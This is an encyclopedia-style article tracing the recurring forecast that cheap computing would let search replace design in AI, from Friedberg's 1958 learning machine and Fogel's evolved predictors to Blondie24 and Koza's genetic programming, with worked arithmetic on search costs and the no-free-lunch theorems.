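# The recurring forecast that cheap computing would let search replace design in AI

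## The forecast and the reasoning behind it

Since the 1950s, some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have forecast that once computing is cheap enough, search will be able to replace design, and machines will find intelligent behavior with little human understanding of how intelligence works. Search here means generating many candidate solutions, scoring them and keeping the best. Design means choosing a solution, or the form that solutions may take, from human understanding of the problem. Researchers have renewed the forecast with one method after another: random changes to short programs in the 1950s, evolved programs in the 1990s, automatic layout of neural networks in the 2010s, and in the 2020s language models that write and rewrite code under selection.

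The reasoning usually runs like this:

1. Evolution produced human minds, and no designer understood them beforehand.
2. Evolution is a kind of search: genomes vary, and the ones that help their bearers survive and reproduce persist.
3. Computers can run searches, and a given amount of computing costs less every few years.
4. So a search on a large enough computer will produce minds too, and before very long.

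Mitchell's introduction to the field, *Genetic Algorithms* (1995), explained the appeal of the first two steps. Evolution follows simple rules, random variation and then selection, yet these rules largely account for the complexity of living things, including human intelligence. Mitchell added that many AI researchers had by then concluded that the rules behind intelligence were too complex for anyone to write down, and preferred to program simple rules from which intelligence might emerge.

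The difficulty comes with the last step. Evolution proves that one search succeeded, but not how much computing such a search needs, and the amount may be very large. According to LessWrong's article on the argument, Shulman and Bostrom estimate that matching evolution's computing would take more than a century of Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles about every two years. Evolution also had a physical world that tested every organism, whereas anyone who runs a search on a computer has to write the test.

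Step 4 also combines three claims that should be scored separately. The sufficiency claim is that enough computing makes the search succeed. The insight claim is that the people who run the search need little understanding of the problem. The date claim is that the search succeeds by a stated year. A search might succeed decades late, or succeed on time only because its makers built most of the answer into its setup. Rich Sutton's well-known 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" makes a related argument, defending versions of the sufficiency and insight claims without giving a date.

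### How a search works

Modeling Commons' *Simple Genetic Algorithm*, a teaching model, searches for a string of bits that contains only ones, which is about the smallest problem that shows the parts of a search. For strings of eight bits, the search space, meaning the set of all candidates the search can produce, has 2^8 = 256 members. The fitness function, the automatic score by which the search ranks candidates, counts the ones in a string. Scoring one string once is one evaluation, and the number of evaluations measures how much computation a search takes.

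A genetic algorithm, a method that John Holland first described in the 1960s, keeps a population of candidates and makes new ones by mutating and recombining the fittest. Suppose each candidate is a string of eight bits, scored by its number of 1s, and the population starts with four random strings: 11100100 and 00011011, which score 4 each, 01000010, which scores 2, and 10000000, which scores 1. Scoring them takes four evaluations. Selection favors the two strings that score 4 as parents. Crossover cuts both after the third bit and swaps the tails, which gives 11111011, with a score of 7, and 00000100, with a score of 1. Mutation occasionally flips a bit at random. If it flips the sixth bit of the better offspring, the string becomes all 1s and the search ends. These numbers were chosen to make the run short; Mitchell gives 50 to 500 generations, or more, as typical.

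Even this small case contains some design, because somebody chose bit strings as the form of a solution and the count of ones as the measure of progress. Such choices are easier to see in another of Mitchell's examples, a robot that has to find its way to an exit. Each candidate is a list of 100 moves, with two bits encoding each move (forward, backward, left or right), and its score depends on how many steps from the exit the robot ends up. The programmer has decided that a fixed list of moves is the right kind of answer, that 100 moves are enough, and that nearness to the exit is a fair sign of progress. Mitchell also warned that success often depends greatly on details such as population size and mutation rate.

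### What blind search costs

Without selection, the search draws candidates at random until one works. If a fraction p = 2^-k of the search space succeeds, the chance that the first success comes on draw n is (1 − p)^(n−1) × p, and the average number of draws needed is 1/p, or 2^k evaluations. The exponent k measures how specific the solution is in bits, meaning the number of yes-or-no facts that a candidate has to get right by luck.

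Remembering past failures barely helps a search. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the expected number of evaluations for a search that never repeats itself as (S + 1)/(n + 1), averaged over all the ways of placing n solutions in a space of size S. For a single solution among the 2^20 strings of twenty bits, this is about 524,000 evaluations. Random guessing that can repeat itself takes about 1,049,000, so a perfect memory halves the search, which is equivalent to shortening the string by one bit.

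The formula can also be used to calculate how specific a solution a laboratory can find with its computers. A search of N evaluations can find solutions of about log₂ N bits, so each doubling of computing power adds one bit. If computing power doubles every two years, as in Moore's law, it doubles ten times in twenty years. Computers are then 1,024 times as powerful and can find solutions ten bits more specific. A laboratory could gain the same ten bits immediately by spending a thousand times as much money.

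The ten bits gained from two decades of hardware progress cover only about two more letters, since one letter from an alphabet of 26 carries 4.7 bits. The biologist Richard Dawkins made a 23-letter phrase from *Hamlet*, METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL, the standard example. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) calculated that one blind guess a second would take about 10^25 years to hit it. The phrase carries 108 bits. A machine that makes a billion guesses a second for a year covers 55 of them, and covering the other 53 would take 53 doublings, or a little over a century of Moore's law. For blind search, then, the sufficiency claim is true of any finite search space but has almost no practical use.

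### Why partial credit changes the sum

Nearly everyone who made the forecast expected selection to build on partial successes rather than search blindly. When selection can build on them, it needs to test far fewer candidates.

A simple search for a hidden string of twenty bits can use a fitness function that counts how many bits of a candidate match. The search starts with a random string, which will have about ten bits wrong. It then repeatedly flips one bit chosen at random and keeps the change if the score rises. When m bits are wrong, a flip has an m/20 chance of correcting one, so an improvement takes 20/m evaluations on average. Going from ten wrong bits to none therefore takes 20 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1), or about 59 evaluations, compared with roughly a million for blind guessing. For a string of forty bits, the search takes about 144 evaluations and blind guessing takes about a trillion.

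Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated a search for the same hidden string in which only getting all twenty bits right earned a reward. The bits were genes that specified the connections of a small neural network. Their genetic algorithm never found the right arrangement, because selection could not favor organisms that were nearly right. They then let some genes leave a connection open, for the organism to set by random trial during its life. An organism whose fixed genes were all correct now had some chance of finding the rest, and a better chance the fewer connections it had left open, so selection could favor organisms that were closer to the answer. Hinton and Nowlan compared this to looking for a needle in a haystack while someone tells you when you are getting close. The population now found the arrangement with far fewer than 2^20 organisms, but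 each organism made many learning trials, so the saving in total trials was smaller than the saving in organisms.

Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, show the same contrast in general form for biological evolution. They considered guessing a word of L letters from an alphabet of K. Guessing the whole word afresh each round takes K^L rounds on average, but keeping each letter once it is right reduces this to about K log L. With K = 40 and L = 20,000, chosen to resemble a genome, there are about 10^32,041 possible words (the paper prints 10^34,040, an error that doesn't affect the argument), and about 390 rounds suffice. Keeping the correct letters likewise cuts Arthur's 10^25 years for the *Hamlet* phrase to ten minutes or less.

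These models make search easier in two ways. First, the guesser learns which letters are right, whereas a real fitness function commonly returns a single number for the whole candidate. Much of the work is then credit assignment, which means working out which parts of a candidate deserve the credit for its success, and the models leave this out. Second, they mostly treat every intermediate string as viable. Arthur examined what happens without that assumption, using the word game in which HEAD must become TAIL one letter at a time and every step must be a real word (HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL). In the worst case, only one path exists and the letters have to come right in a fixed order. The expected time then grows in proportion to the length of the word, rather than to its logarithm as it does when the order is free. This is still far faster than blind guessing, which takes exponential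 time. If no path exists, the search is stuck. A computer program in which one altered character stops everything from running is closer to that situation than a string of independent letters is.

A toy model by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin compares design with search by counting the mutations tried on the way to an organism of complexity N. *On Quantum Effects in a Theory of Biological Evolution* (2011) describes its three scenarios. Exhaustive search takes a number of trials exponential in N, random mutation with cumulative selection takes between N² and N³, and an informed chooser who picks the right mutations in the right order takes about N. For N = 1,000, that means about 10^301 trials for exhaustive search, between a million and a billion for cumulative selection, and about a thousand for the informed chooser. In this example, cheap computing can therefore make up for missing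 insight if it supplies a thousand to a million times as many trials and the fitness function rewards progress along the way. But writing a fitness function that rises steadily from a random program to a mind is itself a demanding design task, and the four-step argument leaves it out.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

Could some sufficiently clever search method do without such help and work on any problem at all? Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that none can. Let f stand for a fitness function on a finite search space, d for a list of scores, and m for the number of distinct evaluations so far. For any two search algorithms a₁ and a₂,

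Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where both sums run over every possible f. Averaged over all problems, every method does equally well. An algorithm that beats random guessing on some problems must lose to it by as much, in total, on the others. Even an algorithm that deliberately climbs toward bad scores does as well on average as one that climbs toward good ones.

A small example shows why. If four candidates can each score 0 or 1, there are sixteen possible fitness functions. Suppose an algorithm tries one candidate and it scores 1. Eight of the sixteen functions fit that result. For any other candidate, four of those eight give a 1 and four give a 0, so the odds are even whichever candidate the algorithm tries next. Past scores give no information about future ones unless the scores are related in some way.

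The theorems do not rule out a general-purpose search that works in the real world. Their average over all problems is a mathematical device, and Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explicitly warns against taking it as a description of the problems people meet. Igel and Toussaint show that when the problems in a set are equally likely, the theorems hold only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that for each fitness function in it, every reshuffling of the same scores among the candidates is in it too. Capping how sharply the score can change between neighboring candidates is normally enough to break that condition.

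Wolpert and Macready stress that structure in a problem justifies a choice of algorithm only if someone knows what the structure is and builds it into the algorithm. Otherwise success depends on the method happening to match the problem, a match they call "alignment". This rules out the extreme version of the insight claim, in which the searcher supplies nothing. The theorems don't establish how much the searcher must supply, and the amount may be modest. The hill climber that needed 59 evaluations relied on little more than the assumption that strings differing in one bit have related scores. The theorems also cover only methods that get information about a problem from the scores of the candidates they try, and they count evaluations without regard to running time.

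### Turing's child machine and Good's date

The idea of reaching intelligence by search is older than most of these results, and one of its first advocates, Alan Turing, was more careful than many who came later. Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming records that Turing wrote of "genetical or evolutionary search" in a 1948 report, with survival value as the criterion, and suggested that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search. Turing (1950) turned this idea into a plan in the paper that introduced the imitation game.

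Turing saw programming, not computer speed, as the main obstacle. Parts of existing machines already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he thought more speed was probably unnecessary. But at his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, about sixty people would need fifty years to write the program for an adult mind, even if they discarded none of their work. He therefore proposed to write a much simpler program, a "child machine", and educate it. The first child machine would probably be poor, so the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine corresponding to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

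Turing expected his method to be faster than evolution. He wrote that "the survival of the fittest is a slow method for measuring advantages" and that an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed it up. The experimenter also need not wait for random mutations, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it. In Chaitin's terms, Turing was counting on something between the second and third scenarios. His plan is poor support for the insight claim because it relies on a designer to guide the search.

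Turing also saw that a teacher who can only reward and punish conveys little information, at most one binary digit per reward or punishment. He guessed that a machine would need no more than a billion binary digits of storage to play the imitation game well. A pupil that had to learn that much from rewards and punishments alone would need about a billion of them, so Turing also wanted the teacher to be able to give orders in a symbolic language.

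Turing described learning as a search for behavior that satisfies the teacher. He recommended random over systematic trial because satisfactory solutions are probably very numerous, an assumption more hopeful than the argument allowed. The number of trials a blind search needs depends on how common good solutions are, the quantity k, and Turing had no measurement of k for minds. His example was to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Only 81 qualifies. Counting up from 51 reaches it on the 31st try, while random picking with repeats takes about 150 tries on average. He looked to the end of the century for a test of his views.

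The statistician I. J. Good was bolder about dates. In a December 1958 lecture at IBM, printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he said it was more likely than not that someone would build a really useful artificial brain within a century. If so, he guessed, it would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which puts it between about 1972 and 1989. Part of his case was that electronic units might run a million times as fast as neurons within ten years. He also thought it might be possible to copy the brain's structure without knowing how it works, and argued that a large enough network with random initial connections would contain every network anyone could need. He suggested that randomness may solve some design problems by evading them. By the arithmetic above, finding the right network inside the large one is harder than making sure it is there.

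Good called natural evolution "extremely wasteful and blind" and expected people to control artificial selection intelligently, much as Turing had. He guessed that the eventual machine would combine partly random networks with an ordinary computer, which would handle the parts of thinking that people had fully analyzed. His predicted date moved from 1978, in a 1962 paper, to "c. 1994 ± 10" in a 1970 paper, according to Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past AI forecasts. The same study warns against treating the period's boldest forecasts as the general view. In a 1972 survey of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, and 42% thought they were more than fifty years away.

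## Random programs and evolved automata, 1958 to 1968

In the summer of 1957 Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student, went to IBM's research center in Poughkeepsie, New York, to see whether a computer could find its own programs. The Harvard Crimson quoted his reasons the following January in *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*. He argued that for machines to translate languages, do imaginative mathematics or practice a profession, either people would have to understand those activities exactly enough to tell a machine how to do them, or someone would have to build a machine that could manage without being told. Friedberg tried the second approach. His reasoning is close to a pure form of the insight claim, though he gave no date.

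### Friedberg's learning machine

Friedberg used an IBM 704 to simulate a much simpler computer, which he called Herman. Herman's programs had 64 instructions of 14 bits each, two bits for the operation and six for each of two addresses. Each program was therefore 896 bits long, and the search space held 2^896, or about 5 × 10^269, programs. A "teacher" set the task and judged the result, and a "learner" altered the program. The tasks were tiny, such as computing the AND of two stored bits (1 if both are 1, otherwise 0) and putting the answer in an assigned place.

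The fraction of programs that work matters more than the total number of programs. Suppose that four particular instructions are enough for a task and that the program never reaches the other sixty. Those sixty can then be anything, so 2^840 programs succeed, or one in 2^56. Other sets of instructions will usually work too, which improves the odds further.

The learner described in *A Learning Machine* (Friedberg, 1958) judged individual instructions rather than whole programs. It tried many programs and chose, for each location, the instruction that had most often been associated with success. Each success raised the odds that the winning program's instructions would appear again in the same locations. The appeal of this method is that judging every possible instruction in every location means judging 64 × 2^14, or about a million, instructions, rather than 10^269 programs.

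The learner solved some very simple problems, but Minsky reported in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), an influential early survey of the field, that it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would. Twenty years of Moore's law would only have made the learner as fast as random guessing already was in 1957. When Friedberg discussed the machine's success with The Harvard Crimson, he said, "I am not satisfied by the way it came about", and put himself about as near to his goal as the first person to see paper stick to a comb was to inventing radio.

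### Why it lost to chance

Minsky gave two reasons why a method that learns from its successes can do worse than one that learns nothing. Both have come up again in nearly every later attempt to search for programs.

Minsky described a "mesa phenomenon" in many hard problems, where a small change to a candidate makes either no difference to its score or a very large one, so the landscape is mostly flat. If only four of a program's 64 instructions do any work, a change at a random location has no effect 15 times out of 16. Friedberg's learner changed one instruction at a time, so it often retested what was in effect the same failing program, whereas random guessing tried a new program every time. Minsky thought that on really difficult problems the trouble was more often finding any significant peak at all than getting stuck on a minor one, which was the usual worry about hill climbing.

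The other reason was credit assignment. Suppose a task needs two particular instructions in two particular locations, and neither helps without the other. Each location can hold 16,384 different instructions, so finding both by chance takes 2^28, or about 268 million, tries on average. Until the pair turns up, the right instructions succeed no more often than the wrong ones, so the learner can't use its tallies to tell them apart. Useless instructions can also get credit, because a program that ignores its input and always writes 0 gives the correct AND for three of the four possible pairs of bits.

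Minsky concluded that only groups of instructions that do a job together, such as subroutines, can earn credit for a working program. Because such groups are built from smaller groups, he did not expect rewards for single instructions to work well. He also thought that many people working on random neural networks failed to see how urgent the problem was. If winning a chess game takes a million decisions, a machine could give each decision a millionth of the credit, but he thought this would work only where the decisions were nearly independent, and that such machines would be weak problem solvers. (Gradient descent, which computes how each parameter of a network affects the error, later shared out credit far better than he expected.)

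### The 1959 sequel

In the second part of *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried to improve the machine's performance by changing how it generated programs and rewarded instructions. In some runs, they also "primed" it with a few useful instructions. According to Minsky, these changes improved the machine's performance, but it remained a little worse than chance.

Friedberg and colleagues were nevertheless hopeful. Machines that scored individual instructions generally did better than those that didn't, and they took this as a sign that counting successes could be the basis for a learning machine. Minsky disagreed. He thought each improvement merely made the search take larger and more random steps, which helped it get off the mesas only by making it more like guessing. He wanted to see at least some better-than-chance results before he would accept that the learning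 mechanism was working.

The two sides were using different baselines, and both comparisons could be correct. Scoring may well help a machine that is severely limited by working in small steps, even if the machine as a whole still does worse than random draws. Minsky's comparison is the relevant one for anyone who wants a working program and has a fixed amount of computer time to find it. Researchers in automatic neural network design faced the same question about baselines sixty years later.

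The 1959 paper did contain one clear success. Friedberg and colleagues treated debugging as a kind of search, and found that it helped to divide a problem into parts and take them in order of difficulty. In the two-instruction example, if each instruction has its own test, finding both takes about 2 × 16,384, or 33,000, tries instead of 268 million. Minsky pointed out that this demonstration used no reinforcement. It worked because the problem was divided, and knowing how to divide a task into parts that can be checked separately is a matter of design.

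### What Minsky wanted instead

Minsky objected to relying on search, not to using it. He thought some trial and error would always remain, because chess and most of mathematics are too complicated to analyze completely. But by his figures, an exhaustive search of checkers involves some 10^40 move choices, and one of chess some 10^120. Even if every particle in the galaxy were a parallel computer, he argued, the chess search would still take impossibly long. He rejected the claim that more computing power would be enough about as directly as anyone in the period: "We cannot expect improvements in 'hardware' alone to solve all our problems".

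He also informally anticipated the no-free-lunch theorems, noting that a device that picks the better of two candidates does not help unless some structure links related candidates.

His preferred example of a program that met these demands was the checkers player that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM in the 1950s. It scored a position by adding up weighted features, such as mobility and control of the center, and it learned the weights. After each move, the program compared its immediate score for a position with the score it got by looking several moves ahead, and used the difference to adjust the weights, so it could learn from every move without waiting for the end of the game. But Samuel had taken the features from human checkers experts, and the look-ahead procedure was also a human idea.

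Minsky prescribed a graded series of problems for learning machines in general, each solvable with methods from earlier ones. The only alternatives he saw were advanced abilities supplied at the start or "fantastic exploratory processes" of the sort found perhaps only in the history of life. He suspected that even evolution had needed early mechanisms that kept useful groups of genes together. If so, anyone who cites evolution as proof that blind search can succeed has to ask how much of that machinery a computer search would need at the start, which Minsky's paper does not estimate.

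### Evolving machines that predict

Lawrence Fogel, an engineer at General Dynamics in San Diego, was more optimistic about evolution. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' biographical page *Dr. Lawrence J. Fogel*, he began a research program in 1961 to produce artificial intelligence by simulating evolution rather than modeling human biology and psychology. The main result was a 1966 book with Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh, *Artificial Intelligence through Simulated Evolution*.

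Fogel, Owens and Walsh defined intelligent behavior as the ability to predict one's environment and to turn each prediction into a suitable response for some goal. They then reduced the environment to a string of symbols, and prediction to naming the next symbol. Most of their book depends on this large design decision.

The candidates were finite-state machines, which are always in one of a fixed number of states. When a machine reads a symbol, a table gives its output and next state based on that symbol and its current state. Two states are enough to predict the sequence 001001001…, for example, because the machine only has to record whether the last 0 was the first or second of its pair.

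*An Introduction to Simulated Evolutionary Optimization* (1994), a survey by Lawrence Fogel's son David, describes the procedure. Each machine in the population reads the symbols observed so far and predicts each next one, and its fitness is its average payoff. Each parent then produces an offspring by mutation, without crossover. The five possible mutations are changing an output, changing a transition between states, adding a state, deleting a state, and changing the starting state. The machines with the best payoffs, whether parents or offspring, become the next parents. After some rounds, the best machine predicts the next, unseen symbol. The actual symbol is then added to the record, and the process continues.

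Selecting whole machines avoids one of Friedberg's difficulties, because nobody has to decide which state deserves the credit. The fitness function also gives partial credit, since a machine that gets seven symbols in ten right beats one that gets six. The same kind of partial credit reduced the computation needed for the hidden-string searches.

### What the evolved machines could do

The lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution* summarize the book and describe its experiments. The first experiments used the repeating pattern 101110011101. The initial three parents were copies of one five-state machine. In each generation, three parents produced three offspring, and the best three of the six survived. After several thousand generations, the final machines had eight to ten states. In the best of the four runs, the machines predicted the pattern perfectly after the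 19th symbol.

The evolved machines can be compared with a simple designed rule that finds the shortest repeat length consistent with all the symbols so far and uses it to predict the next one. On this pattern, the rule checks only a dozen lengths, rejects every length below twelve by the 14th symbol, and makes no mistakes afterward. The evolved machines took a little longer to reach the same point and used far more computation, although they were not programmed to look for repeats.

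Fogel, Owens and Walsh also set the machines to predict prime numbers. The string had a 1 in each prime position and a 0 elsewhere, so it began 01101010001. With a small penalty for each extra state, the machines came to predict well with very few states. The search had found an easy way to satisfy the fitness function, because primes become rarer as numbers get larger. Only 168 of the first 1,000 numbers are prime, so a machine that always answers "not prime" is right 83% of the time.

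The researchers then rewrote the fitness function to reward predicting the rare 1s, giving each correct 1 as many points as there were 0s before it. The machines quickly came to treat multiples of 2 and 3 as not prime, with some hints of the same for multiples of 5. This result was more interesting, and it depended on people who saw what had gone wrong and knew how to correct it. The use of finite-state machines also set a limit on prediction that no amount of computing could remove, because such machines must eventually repeat themselves and the primes never settle into a cycle.

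In another test, people had to predict the next symbol from the previous ten, and the evolutionary process consistently beat them. According to the slides, the comparison could be called unfair because the machines kept adapting through rounds of selection while the people did not. People have also had little reason to become good at this task.

An attempt at pattern recognition failed. The researchers made sixteen signals in four families, with similar numbers and positions of peaks within each family, and evolved a machine to predict each signal. They expected each machine to do well on the other signals in its family. Each machine predicted its own signal very well, but none sorted the others into the intended families, which a person could do by looking at the peaks. Fogel answered that an evolved program need not measure similarity as people do, and that the demand for human-like behavior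 had held AI back. He may be right in general, but the researchers had designed this experiment to find similarity in the human sense.

The book's larger thesis was that evolutionary methods can lead to intelligent artificial systems. Its authors saw no reason to think that humans are the most intelligent creatures possible, and they thought the same process would apply to any well-defined goal. Robert Lindsay reviewed the book critically in *Contemporary Psychology* in 1968. The experiments fell far short of establishing the thesis. They showed that selection can fit small machines to short patterns when the score gives partial credit, but they gave no evidence about how the computation required would grow for larger problems, which a forecast about cheap computing needs.

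The authors left some ideas untested for lack of time and technology, including recombining machines and keeping some lower-ranked parents in case the environment changed. Nearly thirty years later, David Fogel still expected progress to depend on computing. He wrote in a 1994 survey that evolutionary methods had the greatest potential on parallel machines, and that the same procedures could serve diverse problems with "relatively little reprogramming".

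### Blondie24

Around 2000, David Fogel produced the most persuasive example of this line of work, a checkers program called Blondie24. According to Harley's 2002 review of Fogel's book *Blondie24, Playing at the Edge of AI*, Fogel and Kumar Chellapilla, a graduate student who did the programming, evolved it on an ordinary personal computer with a 400 MHz Pentium II.

Each candidate was a neural network that took in the 32 playable squares of the board and rated the position. Its ratings depended on numerical weights, which started out more or less random. In every generation, the program copied the networks, made random changes to the copies' weights, and had each network play at least five games against others in the population. The better-scoring half survived. The networks received no information about which moves had been good, or even which games they had won.

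Fogel chose this arrangement as a challenge to two pioneers. Samuel had hoped for a program that could invent its own features instead of taking them from experts. Allen Newell, whom Minsky quoted with approval, had thought it "extremely doubtful" that a win, loss or draw contained enough information for a program to learn from in any reasonable time. Fogel and Chellapilla tested Blondie24 against people on an internet checkers site, and it reached expert level, a rating above 2000. Harley judged that it had met both challenges, which seems right for checkers. Newell and Minsky had underestimated what selection could do with very sparse feedback.

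Cheaper computing was only part of the reason, because four decades of Moore's law would let a blind search find solutions only about twenty bits more specific. Blondie24's search space was also much easier to search than Friedberg's. A small change to a weight usually changes a network's output only a little, so there are fewer mesas. The opponents came from the same population as the players and improved along with them, so the tournament provided the series of gradually harder problems that Minsky had asked for, without anyone having to write it.

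Fogel and Chellapilla still supplied a good deal by hand. They gave the program the rules of checkers and the piece count, which is the most obvious sign of who is ahead. They also chose the board coding, the network's form, the limits on mutation and the tournament. They used the networks to evaluate positions, with the same division of labor as in Samuel's program, so the idea of scoring positions did not have to come from the search. The search found a good set of weights for a structure that people already knew to be suitable.

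Some reviewers of Fogel's work suspected that Blondie24's skill came entirely from the piece count. He responded by testing it against the kind of baseline that Friedberg's learner had failed to beat, and Blondie24 played much better than any program that decided only by the number and worth of the pieces. Evolution had therefore added something, but nobody could say exactly what, because the knowledge was stored in an array of weights. Anecdotal evidence suggested that the network had come to value mobility, one of the features that human experts had given Samuel's program.

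Fogel treated the result as support for a much wider research program. He argued that AI had spent fifty years mistakenly imitating human behavior and should instead build machines that learn by evolution. But he also said he had no idea how to build a creative general intelligence like HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

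## Koza's genetic programming and the bet on Moore's law

Blondie24's makers chose the form of its network and let evolution adjust the weights. Genetic programming is a way to search for the program itself, the task at which Friedberg's learner failed. It is a genetic algorithm whose candidates are computer programs or program-like structures, such as formulas or instructions for building a circuit. Several researchers tried early versions in the 1980s, and John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, turned the method into a large research effort. In a 1992 book he argued that virtually every problem in AI amounts to a search for a computer program, and that genetic programming can carry out the search. In *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, Koza (2010) reviewed what the method had achieved since then and tied its progress to Moore's law.

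### How programs breed

The user first chooses a function set, which lists the operations a program may use; a terminal set, which lists its inputs and constants; and a fitness function, which scores what the program does. The computer stores each program as a tree, with functions at the branch points and terminals at the leaves.

Suppose the task is to find a formula that fits some data, and the hidden rule is x² + x + 1. The function set is addition and multiplication, the terminal set is x and 1, and the score is the total error at x = −1, 0, 1 and 2. The computer generates a population of random trees and scores them all. Two of the better ones might be (x × x) + 1 and (x + 1) + x, each with a total error of 4. Crossover picks a random point in each tree and swaps the branches below. If it swaps the final 1 of the first formula for the (x + 1) of the second, the offspring are (x × x)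 + (x + 1), which has no error, and 1 + x, which has an error of 6. Selection keeps the first and will probably discard the second. In a real run, this cycle repeats for many generations, with occasional mutations.

Any branch in this example can replace any other and still leave a valid formula. Trees therefore avoid the problem that changing a single character can stop a program from running, although an offspring that runs may still be useless.

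### From one capacitor to Campbell's ladder

In 1996 Koza, Forrest Bennett, David Andre and Martin Keane used genetic programming to design a low-pass filter, a circuit that lets low-frequency signals through and blocks high-frequency ones. Each candidate was a program that built a circuit, starting from a very simple one, often just one wire. The program's functions inserted components, split a connection into series or parallel parts, or joined distant points. A standard circuit simulator then predicted the finished circuit's behavior, and the fitness function compared it with the specification.

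The best circuit in the first, random generation had a single capacitor between the signal line and ground. A capacitor conducts high frequencies more easily than low ones, so this one diverted some of the unwanted signal to ground. The best circuit of the run was a ladder of seven rungs, each with a capacitor to ground and an inductor in the line. It met the specification and infringed a patent George Campbell obtained in 1917.

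Koza explained why such runs start small. To work as a filter, a random circuit with two capacitors and two inductors probably needs both capacitors to lead to ground, both inductors to sit in the line, and all four values to suit one another, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Friedberg's learner had the same trouble with instructions that were useless without each other. But a filter with one correct part already filters a little, and further rungs can improve it, so selection could favor better circuits at each stage. Crossover can also copy a working rung to another place in the ladder, so the search doesn't have to discover it seven times.

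### What counted as competing with people

Koza called a result "human-competitive" if it met any one of eight criteria:

- It matches or improves on a past patent, or would itself be patentable.
- It equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal accepted as new.
- It equals or beats a result in an archive kept by an international panel of experts.
- It is publishable as a new scientific result, regardless of its mechanical origin.
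- It equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem on which people have made steady progress.
- It equals or beats a result that counted as an achievement when someone first discovered it.
- It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty.
- It holds its own in, or wins, a regulated contest against people or human-written programs.

Some of these criteria are lenient. Several measure a modern computer against the standards of an earlier time, and the "holds its own" criterion admitted a soccer program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written ones. The patent criterion has an advantage, though, because a patent office with no stake in genetic programming had judged the original inventions. Koza listed 76 results from many research groups, and 31 of them involved patents. In 29 of those, the search re-created something patented earlier. The other two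 were patentable new inventions, both concerning controllers for industrial machinery.

### Five computers and 28 results

Koza's main evidence about computing power came from his own group, which used five computer systems between 1987 and 2002:

| Computer system | Period | Speed relative to the first | Human-competitive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 1 | 0 |
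| 64-node Transtech | 1994–1997 | 9 | 2 |
| 64-node Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 204 | 12 |
| 70-node Alpha | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | 2 |
| 1,000-node Pentium II | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | 12 |

Koza also saw the results improve in quality. The first machine solved only toy problems. Later machines produced human-competitive results that did not involve patented inventions, then re-created inventions patented in the 20th century, and then ones patented in the 21st. The two new inventions came last, from a run of almost 29 days on the largest machine, where a typical run took 3.4 days.

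Koza acknowledged that machines are hard to compare. Chips, operating systems, networks and genetic programming software differ between systems and research groups, and a cycle on one machine may do more work than on another. In most cases, the simulators used more computer time than the genetic programming did. He claimed only that results were "broadly correlated" with computing power.

A 13,900-fold speed-up is slightly less than 14 doublings. It would let a blind search cover programs less than 14 bits longer in the same time, and a single instruction on Friedberg's machine was 14 bits long. Hardware alone therefore can't explain the step from toy problems to patents. The results depended on problems in which partial solutions earn partial credit.

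Most of the speed-up came from using more processors rather than faster ones. The 1,000-node machine ran 30 petacycles a day (a petacycle is 10^15 processor cycles), or 0.03 petacycles per node, about 14 times the first machine's 0.00216. The remaining factor of 1,000 came from the number of processors. Moore's law presumably helped make so many affordable, but a laboratory with enough money could have bought part of that increase years earlier.

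The table is weak evidence of a trend. The number of results fell from 12 to 2 when the machines became seven times faster, then rose to 12 again, and the group used the systems for different lengths of time. The methods also changed, as the technique of growing circuits from a single wire was introduced in 1996, while the third system was in use. Separating the effect of faster machines from that of new methods would have required running the old methods on the new machines. The apparent rise in quality is also partly due to timing, since the third system was retired in 2000 and had little chance to re-create patents from 2000 and 2001.

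The figures do support the narrower conclusion that, with the methods it had, Koza's group needed much more computing than it owned at the start to re-create six recent circuit patents. Each run that re-created one of them took about 100 petacycles, which would have kept the 1987 machine busy for about 127 years.

### The forecast and the later record

Koza called genetic programming "an automated invention machine" in the abstract of a 2003 talk, *Routine Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Programming*. He made the forecast explicit in his 2010 review. If computing power kept doubling every 18 months, an 80-hour run would take about 48 minutes a decade later and about half a minute a decade after that. (The review gives 48 seconds, but 0.01% of 80 hours is 29 seconds.) He therefore expected human-competitive results to become more numerous, more complex and more impressive.

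Koza gave no numbers for the flow he predicted, which makes the forecast hard to judge, but his own list already fit it poorly. The list has 16 entries for 2005 and 15 for the next four years combined. Six of the 16 were lens designs from a single project, and none of the later entries came from Koza's group, so the drop partly reflects what one laboratory chose to do. Even if the six lens designs are counted as one entry, 2005 has more entries than any later year on the list.

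The "Humies", annual prizes for human-competitive results from any kind of evolutionary computation, provide a longer record. Their *Human-Competitive Awards 2004 – Present* page lists 11 entries in 2004, 23 in 2005, 22 in 2016, 15 in 2025 and 9 in 2026. Entries are a rough measure of such results because they depend on who hears of the prize and applies. But at the rate Koza assumed, computing power would have grown about 1,600-fold between 2010 and 2026. If the number of human-competitive results depended mainly on computing power, entries should have shown some increase over that period.

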